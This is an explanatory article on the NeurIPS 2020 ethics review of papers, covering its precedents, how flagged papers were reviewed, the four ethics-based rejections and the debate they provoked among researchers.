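# The NeurIPS 2020 ethics review and the papers it rejected

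## Why NeurIPS began to review the ethics of papers

In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine learning conferences, sent thirteen submitted papers to ethics reviewers, who had expertise in ethics or policy. It rejected four of the papers on ethical grounds.

NeurIPS had not reviewed the ethics of papers before 2020. That year it accepted about 1,900 papers and put only thirteen through ethics review, all of which had strong technical reviews. The program chairs, the researchers who run the selection of papers and make the final decisions, rejected four of the thirteen. In doing so, they took a position on whether a conference may turn down sound work because of the harm it could do, a question machine learning researchers had mostly left alone. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst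 and colleagues, 2021) reports the chairs' counts of reviewed and rejected papers.

### Who decides on a paper

*No Encore for Encore?* (Narayanan and Zevenbergen, 2015) explains that computer scientists publish their most prestigious work in conference proceedings rather than in journals. A NeurIPS paper is worth about as much to a young machine learning researcher as an article in a leading journal is to a biologist. Companies also want to publish there. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) found that nearly two in five of the papers accepted in 2020 had an industry affiliation, and 13% were affiliated with Google.

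Authors can still post a rejected paper online as a preprint, without peer review, or submit it to another conference. But they lose the endorsement and audience that come with acceptance at NeurIPS.

At NeurIPS, several technical reviewers judge each paper's scientific quality. An area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of about twenty papers, weighs their opinions and recommends a decision. Senior area chairs check those recommendations, and the program chairs make the final decision. Until 2020, the review criteria did not require any of them to look for ethical problems.

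### What institutional review boards leave out

Universities already had ethics committees, but in the United States these are not meant to consider the long-range effects of research. An institutional review board (IRB) approves research on human subjects before it begins. A federal regulation, the Common Rule, requires the board to find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained. Under the same passage, as published on eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* (2021) reproduces the rule's own example, an effect on public policy.

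If a researcher filmed volunteers walking to train a system that recognises people by their gait, the board would ask about consent forms and the storage of the footage. Under the rule, it should not consider which police forces might later buy the system.

Much machine learning research never goes before an institutional review board. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person from whom the investigator obtains data by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, so research on existing, anonymous data usually falls outside it. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, urged boards to consider risks to people other than a study's subjects, such as the sexual partners of volunteers in a vaccine trial. It acknowledged that published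 findings from research on anonymous data could harm whole groups, and that the regulations did not cover this problem. It left the problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

Research funders did ask about wider effects. The US National Science Foundation judges grant proposals on their "broader impacts" as well as their intellectual merit, but Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders' criteria tend to ask only about benefits. They also describe an experiment in which a British funder asked nanoscience applicants to list environmental, health and societal risks. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had lacked guidance on how to do more.

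### The censorship paper at SIGCOMM

The nearest precedent for the NeurIPS ethics review came from computer networking and security research, where experiments often affect real users. The program committees that review papers for conferences in these fields were once small enough to discuss every submission in one room. Senior researchers told Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues that ethical concerns came up informally in those discussions (*Reflection, Education, Consistency*, 2026). In 2013 USENIX Security became the first of the four leading security conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers, in a single sentence. The other three followed in 2015 and 2017. Several networking conferences, including SIGCOMM, began to require IRB approval for research on users and reserved the right to judge a paper's "ethical soundness" themselves, though they seldom rejected papers on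 that ground.

SIGCOMM's hardest case came in 2015. Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster wanted to know which websites governments block, which normally requires volunteers inside the country who accept some risk. Their paper, *Encore*, describes a way to find out without volunteers. A website owner adds a line of code to a page. Each visitor's browser then tries, invisibly and without the visitor's consent, to load something from a site that a government may be blocking, and reports whether it succeeded. By January 2015, according to Narayanan and Zevenbergen, at least 17 site owners had installed the code, and measurements had come in from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran.

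The committee objected that a visitor who lived under a regime without due process might suffer for a request to a banned site that he or she never meant to make. It also thought that most people who live with censorship would refuse to take part if asked. Burnett and Feamster answered that consent was impractical because it meant explaining web technology across language barriers. They added that consent could even increase the danger, because a user who had agreed to the test could no longer plausibly deny knowing about it. Narayanan and Zevenbergen doubted that deniability would help much in a country without fair trials.

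The researchers started the experiment in March 2014 with more than 300 web addresses. After a graduate student, Ben Zevenbergen, raised the risk to users, they cut the list to Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, which ordinary web pages contact all the time, according to Bit by Bit's *Encore*. They also asked their IRBs to review the project, first at Georgia Tech and then, at the request of SIGCOMM's chairs, at Princeton. Both boards declined, holding that it was not human subjects research.

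SIGCOMM published the paper with a signed statement from the program committee at the top, which it had never done before. The committee wrote that it would have rejected the paper without review if the authors had not consulted their IRBs, or if the IRBs had found the work unethical. Because the boards "did not flag the research as unethical", the committee went ahead with the paper, but endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. This reasoning is odd, because the boards had said Encore was outside their remit and so had never judged whether it was ethical.

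*Ethics in Networked Systems Research* (Zevenbergen, 2015) reports that the debate made SIGCOMM's parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), realise that it had no formal procedure for such decisions. SIGCOMM held a workshop for 55 people from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Their main suggestion was that reviewers and authors should discuss a case over time instead of receiving a single verdict from above. They also proposed that conferences publish fictionalised versions of rejected papers, so that others could learn why they were rejected without a "hall of shame".

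Narayanan and Zevenbergen had deeper doubts about having program committees judge ethics. The members are technical experts who rarely know research ethics, and because each committee disbands after its conference, knowledge of its decisions is lost. The review also comes after the work is done, too late to prevent any harm caused by the experiment itself. The timing matters less when the feared harm would come from publication, which is the kind of harm IRBs don't consider.

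### The proposal of 2018

The idea that peer reviewers across computer science should consider such harms came from the ACM's Future of Computing Academy. In *It's Time to Do Something*, a 2018 blog post reissued as a paper in 2021, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists described only the benefits of their work. They compared this to doctors writing up a treatment and leaving out the side effects. They proposed that reviewers require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

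As a rough threshold for "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that had received significant press coverage. They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They replied that authors already make forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and that many bad outcomes had been predictable, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs.

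One of the proposal's examples is an imaginary paper that predicts illness from people's social media posts and doesn't mention privacy or insurance. Under the proposal, reviewers should reject it because it misdescribes its own effects. To get it accepted, the authors would have to discuss those effects rigorously, but an argument that the work does more good than harm would be "advisable (although not required)".

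Hecht and colleagues argued that several conferences, including NeurIPS, which they called by its older abbreviation, NIPS, should publish a paper even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good, allowing for future research and policy that might reduce the harm. Reviewers would judge how rigorously the authors had disclosed the paper's impacts, but the impacts themselves would not decide whether it was published. The field would instead discourage such work by holding a pattern of harmful projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion. Hecht and colleagues were stricter about grant proposals, because they thought taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them.

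Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that NeurIPS's requirement for impact statements mirrored this proposal. The conference website also linked to the proposal, which provides no grounds for rejecting a paper that is candid about serious harm.

### Dual-use research and three kinds of concern

Rejecting a paper is hardest to justify when its authors mean well, as they may in dual-use research. This is research done for a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause harm. For example, a film studio can use a machine learning model that generates realistic audio and video to dub an actor into another language, but someone else can use the same model to make a politician appear to say something they never said.

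Misuse is only one of the things that can worry an ethics reviewer, and it helps to keep three questions apart.

- **Was the research conducted properly?** This covers consent, privacy and the treatment of the people whose data the researchers use. Encore's main difficulty lay here.
- **Is the intended use harmful?** Suppose a paper presents a system that picks out members of an ethnic minority in street-camera footage, and the system does exactly what its designers want. Nobody has to misuse it for harm to follow, and the objection is to the purpose.
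- **Could others misuse it?** The purpose may be blameless. A reviewer has to guess what strangers will do with the results, how much the paper adds to what they can already do, and whether a rejection would stop them when a preprint is a few clicks away.

The security researchers who spoke to Hantke and colleagues made a coarser distinction, between harm from doing the research and harm from publishing it. This groups a bad purpose with a risk of misuse, though a reviewer would need quite different evidence for each. One paper can also raise several concerns at once. Burnett and Feamster wrote that attackers could use tools like Encore to endanger people, and they saw this as a reason to publish because it showed that browsers needed stricter security rules. Defenders of dual-use work in security often argue similarly that weaknesses exist whether or not anyone describes them, but get fixed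 only if someone does.

### Two measures for 2020

By 2020 the complaints had reached machine learning. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the description of a workshop at that year's conference, traces the new rules to growing concern over the conduct and effects of research, including research that NeurIPS had published. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, gave the technology news site VentureBeat the example of an algorithm from the previous year's conferences that writes comments and could spread misinformation. She added that industry turns results into products so fast that researchers should think about uses while still writing the paper.

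The organisers announced two measures alongside the call for papers in early 2020. One was the broader impact statement, a section on the good and bad effects the work could have on society. Every paper needed one, though for very theoretical work authors could write that it did not apply. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in the camera-ready version, the final text of an accepted paper, to avoid revealing authors' identities during review. In their own announcement, however, the organisers asked for the section in the submission itself. Littman conceded that norms for writing the statements barely existed and said he expected them to form over several years.

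The other measure was the ethics review. Littman said that technical reviewers and area chairs would assess a paper only on its technical contribution. If someone flagged a paper as possibly raising an ethical concern, it would go to a second set of reviewers with expertise in ethics and machine learning, and NeurIPS would accept it only if they approved it too. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because its broader impact statement was thin, but a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds even if its statement was thorough.

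## How the 2020 review worked and what it decided

The evaluation criteria in NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds. After the familiar criteria of technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity, the program chairs added that a submission could be rejected for "ethical considerations", "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Their two examples were methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias" and those with "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Ofer (2020), in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, pointed out that the passage was new that year.

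The two examples set different tests. A paper can reinforce unfair bias without anyone intending it. For instance, a hiring model trained on a firm's past decisions may mark women down even if its designers only wanted to save the firm time. The other example applies only when harm or injury is the main purpose of the work. The chairs introduced both examples with the word "including", so they could also reject a paper for other ethical faults, but the call did not specify any others.

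Four program chairs signed the call. NeurIPS's press release (2020) gives their affiliations: Hsuan-Tien Lin of National Taiwan University, Maria-Florina Balcan of Carnegie Mellon University, Raia Hadsell of DeepMind and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato of Facebook AI Research. They appointed Iason Gabriel of DeepMind as ethics adviser. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 review as a pilot and Gabriel as its chair.

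### Two questions on the review form

Technical reviewers answered two questions about ethics on the form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020). In question 11 they indicated whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work (yes, no or only partially). In question 12, which repeated the call's two examples, they indicated whether the paper raised potential ethical concerns (yes or no) and briefly explained a yes. A yes to question 12 flagged the paper, and reviewers had to keep the flag separate from their overall score, which ran from 1 to 10.

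The *NeurIPS 2020 FAQ for Authors* promised that no paper would be rejected solely because of its broader impact section. Reviewers would only check whether the section was adequate.

The call said that a paper could be rejected on ethical grounds, which applied to the work itself, while the FAQ said that it could not be rejected for its statement about the work's effects. Suppose a paper presents a system that listens to insurance claims by phone and picks out the callers who are lying. If the authors write only two careless sentences about its effects, a reviewer can answer no to question 11, but the paper cannot be rejected for that. If the reviewer fears that the system will mistake a stammer for a lie, that concern belongs under question 12, and the chairs could reject the paper even if the authors had discussed the stammer at length.

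Readers had to work this out for themselves. In *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University and a co-author of Nanayakkara and colleagues' study of the statements, compared reading the official messages to "doing a puzzle". She assumed that a reviewer who objected to a paper would have to point to the work itself, but found the wording ambiguous. The FAQ added to the confusion by linking to the proposal by Hecht and colleagues, under which the impacts themselves don't affect the decision.

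Hullman also noticed that the statement and the work could be hard to separate in practice. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a paper until they read about the danger in a candid impact statement, and then flag it. Any rejection would formally be based on the work, but the statement would have prompted it.

The 2020 call for papers allowed NeurIPS to reject a paper solely on ethical grounds. The chairs attributed four rejections to ethical considerations, and all four papers had strong technical reviews. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) incorrectly states that NeurIPS gained this power only in 2021.

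Liu and colleagues cite *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, a post by the following year's program chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), but it doesn't support them either. The chairs wrote that ethics reviews would "continue" and that ethics reviewers had no authority to reject papers, though program chairs could do so in extreme cases. They did not describe the chairs' power to reject papers as new. Perhaps Liu and colleagues extended the FAQ's promise about impact statements to ethics in general. Hullman, one of their co-authors, had quoted both the criterion and the four rejections in December 2020.

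### From a flag to a decision

Before any reviewer saw the form, area chairs spent part of June looking for papers that were very likely to fail, and senior area chairs checked their choices. *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (Synced, 2020) reported that the conference received 9,467 full submissions. Of these, 184 were withdrawn or broke rules such as the page limit, and the early cut removed 11%. That left about 8,200 papers for full review.

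The technical reviewers, who had four to six papers each, wrote their reviews between 6 and 24 July. Under the reviewer guidelines, a paper flagged by one of them went on to ethics review only if the paper's area chair shared the concern. Area chairs had little guidance for this decision. The *AC & SAC Guidelines* (2020), NeurIPS's instructions for area chairs and senior area chairs, cover late reviews, conflicts of interest and borderline scores, but not ethics review.

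A flagged paper also needed strong technical reviews to qualify for ethics review. This condition appeared in a blog post that the program chairs published after the decisions, which Hullman quotes at length; it was not in the reviewer guidelines. According to the chairs, a pool of 22 ethics reviewers then assessed the papers that qualified. Their expertise included AI policy, fairness and transparency, and ethics and machine learning.

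It is less clear how much weight an ethics reviewer's opinion carried. Littman had told VentureBeat that a flagged paper needed the ethics reviewers' approval, which would have given them a veto. But the program chairs later wrote that the four rejections followed a thorough assessment involving the original technical reviewers, the area chair, the senior area chair and themselves. They did not say whether anyone had overruled an ethics reviewer, whether to accept a paper or to reject one.

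The published timetable had no separate stage for ethics review. Authors could submit a one-page response to their reviews from 7 to 13 August, and the chairs reserved the right to seek further reviews after that. An ethics reviewer's objection could therefore have arrived too late for the authors to reply. The program chairs and senior area chairs made the decisions between 4 and 17 September, and authors learned the outcome on 25 September.

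By that point the review was no longer anonymous. Technical reviewers and area chairs could not see who had written a paper, but senior area chairs and program chairs could. Knowing who wrote a paper can help in judging an ethical question, for instance if the author works for the company or police force that would use the system. It also exposes the decision to suspicions of favouritism or a grudge, which are hard to answer when the reasons for the decision are secret.

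### Thirteen papers

Thirteen papers met the conditions. The table shows what happened to them, with each group as a share of the thirteen and of the roughly 8,200 papers that technical reviewers read.

| Outcome | Papers | Share of ethics reviews | Share of papers in full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected on ethical grounds | 4 | 31% | 0.05% |
| Conditionally accepted | 7 | 54% | 0.09% |
| Not stated | 2 | 15% | 0.02% |
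| Total | 13 | 100% | 0.16% |

Conditional acceptance would become final only after the area chair had checked that the camera-ready version, due on 22 October, included the specified changes. Some authors had to revise their broader impact sections thoroughly, discussing the risks and ways to reduce them more clearly. Others had to change the research itself, for example by removing "problematic datasets".

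The impact statement mattered more than the FAQ suggested. About 9% of submissions lacked one, and the chairs rejected none of them for that, though they required a statement in the camera-ready version. But once a paper was flagged and had an ethics review, its acceptance could depend on a better statement.

The passage that commentators quote from the chairs' post does not account for the remaining two papers. Presumably the chairs accepted both without conditions, but they could also have rejected one for some other reason, or its authors could have withdrawn it. The seven conditional acceptances were also not final when the chairs wrote the post. If an area chair had found a revision inadequate, the number of rejections would have risen. In December, VentureBeat still reported four rejections.

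One paper in about 630 went through ethics review, and one in about 2,000 failed it. These rates are a poor measure of how common ethical problems were in machine learning research that year. For example, a paper that claimed to detect a person's sexuality from a photograph, with forty subjects and no proper comparison, might get low scores from the technical reviewers and an ethics flag from one of them. It would not be counted, because the conference would reject it anyway and an ethics review would not change the decision. The counts also leave out papers that area chairs removed in June, papers whose flags the area chair dismissed, and papers with problems that no reviewer noticed.

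It is fairer to compare these figures with the roughly 1,900 papers that were good enough for NeurIPS to accept. Thirteen is about one in 150 of that total, and four is about one in 475. Both shares are still small, and both depend on somebody having flagged a paper.

Restricting ethics review to strong papers reduced the work for a small pool of reviewers, but it meant that weak papers got no expert feedback on ethics. Their authors could fix the technical faults and submit the same idea elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues, who ran the 2021 review, dropped the restriction because they wanted to teach authors as well as screen papers.

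### What the chairs did not publish

The conference published the names of its ethics reviewers and the total number of rejections, but not the titles or subjects of the four papers or the reasons for rejecting them. Under the call for papers, NeurIPS released the reviews, the area chairs' summaries and the authors' responses only for papers it had accepted. Reviewers had to keep everything else confidential.

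No author appears to have publicly identified a paper as one of the four. Since NeurIPS allowed preprints, some of the papers may well be online without any indication that the conference rejected them on ethical grounds.

Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, had suggested an ethics board for his own field in 2014, mainly to handle plagiarism and disputes over credit. In *The Ethics Board* (2021), he wrote that he could not tell what criteria had led to the four rejections. He could imagine legitimate reasons, such as breaching professional ethics or unknowingly relying on biased data, but he saw "a fine line" between these and rejecting papers because someone dislikes their results or the questions they address.

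The four rejections don't establish that NeurIPS ever refused a paper because of what other people might do with it. If the chairs accepted seven papers on condition that a section was rewritten or a dataset dropped, the four rejected papers presumably had faults that no such change could fix. Those faults could have included research done without consent, a system built for an objectionable purpose, or a method that was too easy to misuse.

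### Three invented papers

What remains is the wording of the criterion, which can be tried out on invented cases.

Suppose a paper describes a weapon-aiming method that lets a drone with a cheap camera pick a person out of a crowd, follow them and choose when to fire. Its primary purpose is injury. The authors might object that better aim spares bystanders, but the system still works by shooting someone. They would be more likely to pass review if they described the same mathematics as a way of tracking pedestrians, tested it on street scenes and left the drone out. A reviewer would then see a tracking paper with many peaceful uses. A test of purpose depends heavily on what authors choose to disclose, and it is hardest on those who are frank. In its later code of ethics, NeurIPS explicitly names weapons and refuses research whose "primary goal" is to make them more lethal. Authors could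 avoid that rule in the same way.

The call's examples would not cover every reasonable complaint about a face-recognition model trained on withdrawn data. For example, researchers might want to help people unlock their phones, which is a harmless purpose, and train a model on a million photographs that were collected from the web without permission. The collection was taken down after complaints, but copies still circulate, and the researchers use one. If they test the model for unfair bias and find equal error rates for dark-skinned and other faces, neither of the call's examples applies, although the people in the photographs still have a reasonable complaint.

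The chairs could still have acted, because their list was open-ended. They made some of that year's acceptances conditional on the removal of problematic datasets, and the same condition seems natural here. The authors would have had less than four weeks to remove the dataset, retrain the model on another and report the new results. If the paper's main finding depended on the size of the withdrawn dataset, it might have had little left to report.

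The third case is a general text generator. It summarises documents, answers questions and drafts letters, but it can also write thousands of fake comments on a proposed law, each in a different voice. Its purpose is to produce text of any kind, so the "primary purpose" test does not cover it. The criterion applies more easily to the model's bias than to its use for disinformation. If the model has picked up slurs and stereotypes from the web, it may well reinforce unfair bias, and a reviewer could flag it for that alone.

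One real paper of this type, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", won one of the three Best Paper Awards at NeurIPS 2020. In it, OpenAI researchers presented the text generator GPT-3. VentureBeat reported that participants in one of the conference's workshops were examining the model's anti-Muslim bias that same week. The award shows that a model's general potential for misuse did not prevent a paper from being accepted or even winning a prize, though it doesn't show that the chairs thought GPT-3 was harmless.

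Most dual-use research is like the text generator. Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose by definition, so a rule about primary purpose doesn't cover it, however bad the possible misuse. A reviewer who wanted to stop such a paper would have had to find unfair bias in it or rely on the open-ended word "including".

In their post after the decisions, however, the program chairs wrote that reviewers could flag papers "with undue risk of harm", without mentioning purpose. This phrase could cover the text generator as well as the tracking paper, because a risk can come from a stranger's misuse as well as from the authors' own plans. It is also harder to apply, because a reviewer has to estimate how likely the misuse is and how much damage it would do, and then decide when the risk becomes "undue". "Undue" might mean greater than the benefits, or greater than the risk from methods already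 published. The chairs did not define the word in the passage that commentators quote.

Authors who submitted in June had only the narrower wording to go by, and so did the technical reviewers, since question 12 repeated it. The chairs may have summarised their own criterion loosely, or the ethics reviewers may have weighed the risk of misuse and rejected papers for it. We would need the reasons for the four decisions to know which happened.

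## How researchers reacted

The new rules started an argument on Twitter within days of the announcement in February 2020. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that writing a broader impact statement might make some authors reconsider whether to submit their work. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked her for an example of a paper that its authors should hold back for that reason. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the exchange.

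Joe Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast and popular program for finding objects in images, offered himself as the example. He had stopped researching computer vision, and in a tweet of 20 February, reproduced in The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, he wrote that "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". YOLO is a clear case of dual-use research, since software that detects pedestrians for a driverless car can also detect them for a drone. Some researchers thought he was wrong to quit. One told him he could have used his reputation to warn others, and some suggested he work on medical images instead. Redmon has since returned to the field and builds models for environmental and humanitarian groups at Ai2, a research institute in Seattle.

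Grosse feared that the policy would trivialise important issues. He argued that predicting a technology's effects on society takes expertise, so specialists should do it rather than researchers who write technical papers. According to VentureBeat, he also proposed requiring corporate sponsors to describe their own impact on society. Redmon replied that researchers couldn't excuse themselves from a question because it was hard and other people could work on it. Deborah Raji called the wish to leave it to ethics specialists "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She attributed some of the alarm to training, since her own education had given her no vocabulary for these questions.

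Grosse was talking about authors' competence, while Redmon and Raji were talking about their responsibility. They could all be right, because authors may have a duty to think about misuse and still be bad at predicting it. The ethics review partly addressed Grosse's objection, because people with relevant expertise would assess the difficult papers. But they would see a paper only if a technical reviewer, probably no better trained in ethics than its authors, had noticed a problem.

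On the forum LessWrong, readers of Ofer's post about the call for papers were mostly cautious. David Kristoffersson welcomed the statements but expected that, without guidance, authors would interpret the task in wildly different ways. Another reader cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A third dismissed the requirement as "wokeness gone wild", a complaint that became much louder in December.

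### What authors did with the statements

For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the Montreal company Element AI asked researchers how they had handled the new section. They distributed an anonymous online questionnaire through research mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. Fifty people replied. Most were academics, a third were graduate students, and 74% had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year.

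A large majority of those who submitted papers spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it with their co-authors and no outside help. Almost half said it wasn't challenging. Some theorists found the exercise speculative because their work was so far from any application, and other respondents treated it as a bureaucratic constraint. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Supporters valued the thinking the statement forced them to do. When asked whether "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, 44% agreed and 56% didn't.

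More than three-quarters of the submitters believed their statements had not affected the decisions on their papers. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge whether a statement was adequate, but 43% were confident that theirs was. Most submitters who had spent less than an hour on their statement still had their papers accepted.

These percentages are uncertain because only about 37 respondents had submitted a paper, so one person's answer moves a figure by almost three percentage points. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply, and the questions were about the statement rather than the ethics review. Still, an author who thinks nobody will use the statement has little reason to spend a day writing it.

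The published statements were much as the survey suggested they would be. Ashurst and colleagues collected all 1,898 of them and found an average length of 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable". Researchers opted out in this or a similar way in about 10% of papers, including a quarter of theory papers but only 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Words related to "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, against 3.6 for words related to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, since an author can mention a benefit to hospitals without using any such word.

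Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely. Bias came up in 24%, privacy in 19% and environmental effects in 10%. Some authors did not mention any harms or denied that there were any. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the process had in many ways encouraged minimal effort, although some authors had used the unlimited space for a serious analysis.

### The dispute of December 2020

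The ethics review drew little public comment until December, when the conference met and people learned that the review had led to rejections. Pedro Domingos, a retired machine learning professor at the University of Washington, called the rejections alarming. In tweets quoted by GeekWire, he asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias in ethics reviews, and since when scientific conferences had been in the business of "policing the perceived ethics of technical papers".

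Domingos's argument about bias depends on what the conference meant by "unfair bias", one of its two examples of grounds for rejection. In *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (The Spectator, 2020), he wrote that learning algorithms are mathematical formulas with no knowledge of race or sex, and can no more be racist than the formula y = ax + b. In his view, "debiasing" an algorithm means adding a bias in favour of particular groups. For example, a lender that insists on accepting equal numbers of men and women may have to turn away better-qualified applicants. On this view, a reviewer who rejects a paper for unfair bias is enforcing a political preference.

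The statistician Andrew Gelman answered Domingos in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Gelman wrote that the formula may be neutral, but if x is biased, ax + b will be too. For example, an algorithm trained on arrest records will reproduce any prejudice in who was arrested. But Gelman thought Domingos was half right, because bias depends on the setting and attempts to remove it can make things worse.

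One of Gelman's readers pointed out that some definitions of fairness contradict one another, which supports Domingos's position more than his own example does. A parole score is calibrated if, in every group, 60% of the people given a 60% risk reoffend. It is balanced if the average score among people who reoffend is the same in every group, and so is the average among people who do not. When two groups reoffend at different rates, no score can be both calibrated and balanced unless it predicts perfectly. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether the same model was unfair, and the call for papers did not specify which definition to use. This is a good reason to define the criterion but hardly a reason to drop it, since conferences still ask reviewers to judge novelty even though they disagree about what counts as novel.

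Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Accenture's work on responsible AI, thought Domingos was dismissing methods he didn't know. She replied that qualitative research has its own rigour and that ethical assessment can be "generalizable and sustainable". Her reply answers the claim that ethics is only opinion, but it doesn't show that the NeurIPS reviewers used such methods, and nobody outside the process could check whether they did.

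Domingos's position on whether a conference should judge the ethics of papers was narrower than his tweets implied. He complained in The Spectator that people had taken his attack on politicisation as a denial that any ethical considerations were valid. In Quillette's *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021), he described the rule against work with "a primary purpose of harm or injury" as less controversial than the rule about bias. If he would accept a conference rejecting a paper under the first rule, then he agreed that it may sometimes judge the ethics of technical work, and he was disputing which grounds it should use. Neither essay discusses the harder case of a useful method that other people could misuse.

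Oren Etzioni, then head of the institute where Redmon now works, told GeekWire that considering the ethical impact of AI research was "absolutely essential", but he found it hard to dispute what Domingos said about online attacks and the refusal to allow a free exchange of ideas. One can hold both views without deciding whether NeurIPS should reject papers. Hecht and colleagues, after all, had wanted authors to disclose harms and conferences to publish the papers anyway.

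The argument soon turned into personal quarrels, and the leaders of Domingos's former department publicly criticised his conduct. They also wrote about the review, saying that a potential for harm "does not necessarily negate the value" of a line of research, but that no researcher should be excused from considering it and the field should support attempts to find out which methods work.

### Rejection without reasons

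Without the chairs' reasons, nobody outside could tell whether the four papers were rejected for how the research was done or for the question it studied, a distinction Lance Fortnow called a "fine line" in *The Ethics Board*. For example, a paper might claim to predict people's political views from photographs of their faces. The chairs might reject it because the researchers took the photographs from a dating site without permission, in which case another team could repeat the study properly. Or the chairs might think that nobody should study the question. If they publish only a count, researchers can't tell whether to get consent next time or change their subject.

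Fortnow's distinction is less clear for dual-use research. A reviewer who fears that a police state will use the face-reading method objects to the result because of what people could do with it, and may not dislike the question. If conferences may refuse papers for that reason, they need to explain the danger, or authors will reasonably suspect the motive that worried Fortnow. One of his readers asked whether the criteria were transparent, and remarked that it would be ironic if an ethics review's criteria were not.

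The chairs had reasons not to explain the rejections in detail, since doing so could identify the authors or publicise the misuse. But they could have described the type of concern behind each rejection without giving the paper's title. A 2015 SIGCOMM workshop had already suggested publishing fictionalised cases.

### Whether authors gained by staying silent

Jessica Hullman's criticism concerned the authors' incentives. As an outsider who did not publish at NeurIPS, Hullman asked what she would do if she knew of a danger in her own work that reviewers might miss. Her argument runs as follows:

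1. Authors have usually thought about their topic for longer than the reviewers have, so they may know of risks that the reviewers don't.
2. If they describe such a risk in the impact statement, a reviewer will learn of it.
3. The reviewer can then flag the paper.
4. A flag can lead to rejection.
5. If the authors leave the risk out, the reviewers may never notice it. If they notice it anyway, the authors are no worse off than if they had described it.

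It follows that an author who cares only about acceptance is "slightly safer" keeping quiet.

NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, but all of these steps would still be possible because the chairs would formally be rejecting the work. The promise also makes it less risky for authors to stay silent, because a thin statement alone can't get a paper rejected. The process Michael Littman first described would have avoided the problem by not showing reviewers the statements.

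The last step of this argument is the weakest, because leaving out risks did sometimes put a paper's acceptance in doubt. In 2020 the chairs made some acceptances conditional on a clearer discussion of risks, and reviewers kept asking for this in 2021. Liu and colleagues examined 96 ethics reviews from 2021 and found that two-thirds recommended adding material to the paper, while only 6% recommended removing any. Some reviewers criticised authors for ignoring negative effects. However, the ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers remained private, and any authors rejected for their candour would be in that group.

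The advantage of silence probably depends on how visible the risk is. If reviewers are bound to notice it, authors do better to discuss it first. If only the authors know about it, Hullman's argument holds, though these are the risks that would be most useful to disclose. The GPT-3 paper won a prize even though it had the longest statement of 2020, at 4,337 words, with sections on misuse, fairness and energy use. But it was already well known that a text generator could write misinformation.

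Most survey respondents thought the statements made no difference to decisions, so they had little reason to fear being candid or to make an effort. Lack of effort, rather than concealment, may explain why the statements of 2020 were short and cheerful.

Conferences have since tried to change the incentive. NeurIPS tells reviewers that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations and possible harm, and NeurIPS (2026) repeats the instruction in its guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for conferences on language technology, warns authors that they may fare worse if reviewers discover a limitation the paper doesn't acknowledge. This advice should help with ordinary weaknesses, but it can't do much about a grave danger, because a reviewer who learns of one from a candid author still has to flag the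 paper.

Hullman thought that the organisers hadn't decided what the statements were for. If the purpose was to make authors reflect, they could do that without showing the result to anyone who had a say over their paper. But some advocates seemed to want the statements so that others could judge which technologies the field should pursue, and that gave authors a reason to withhold information. She wanted computer scientists to think about harm, but doubted that calling the process an experiment would win their trust.

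### Risks and remedies

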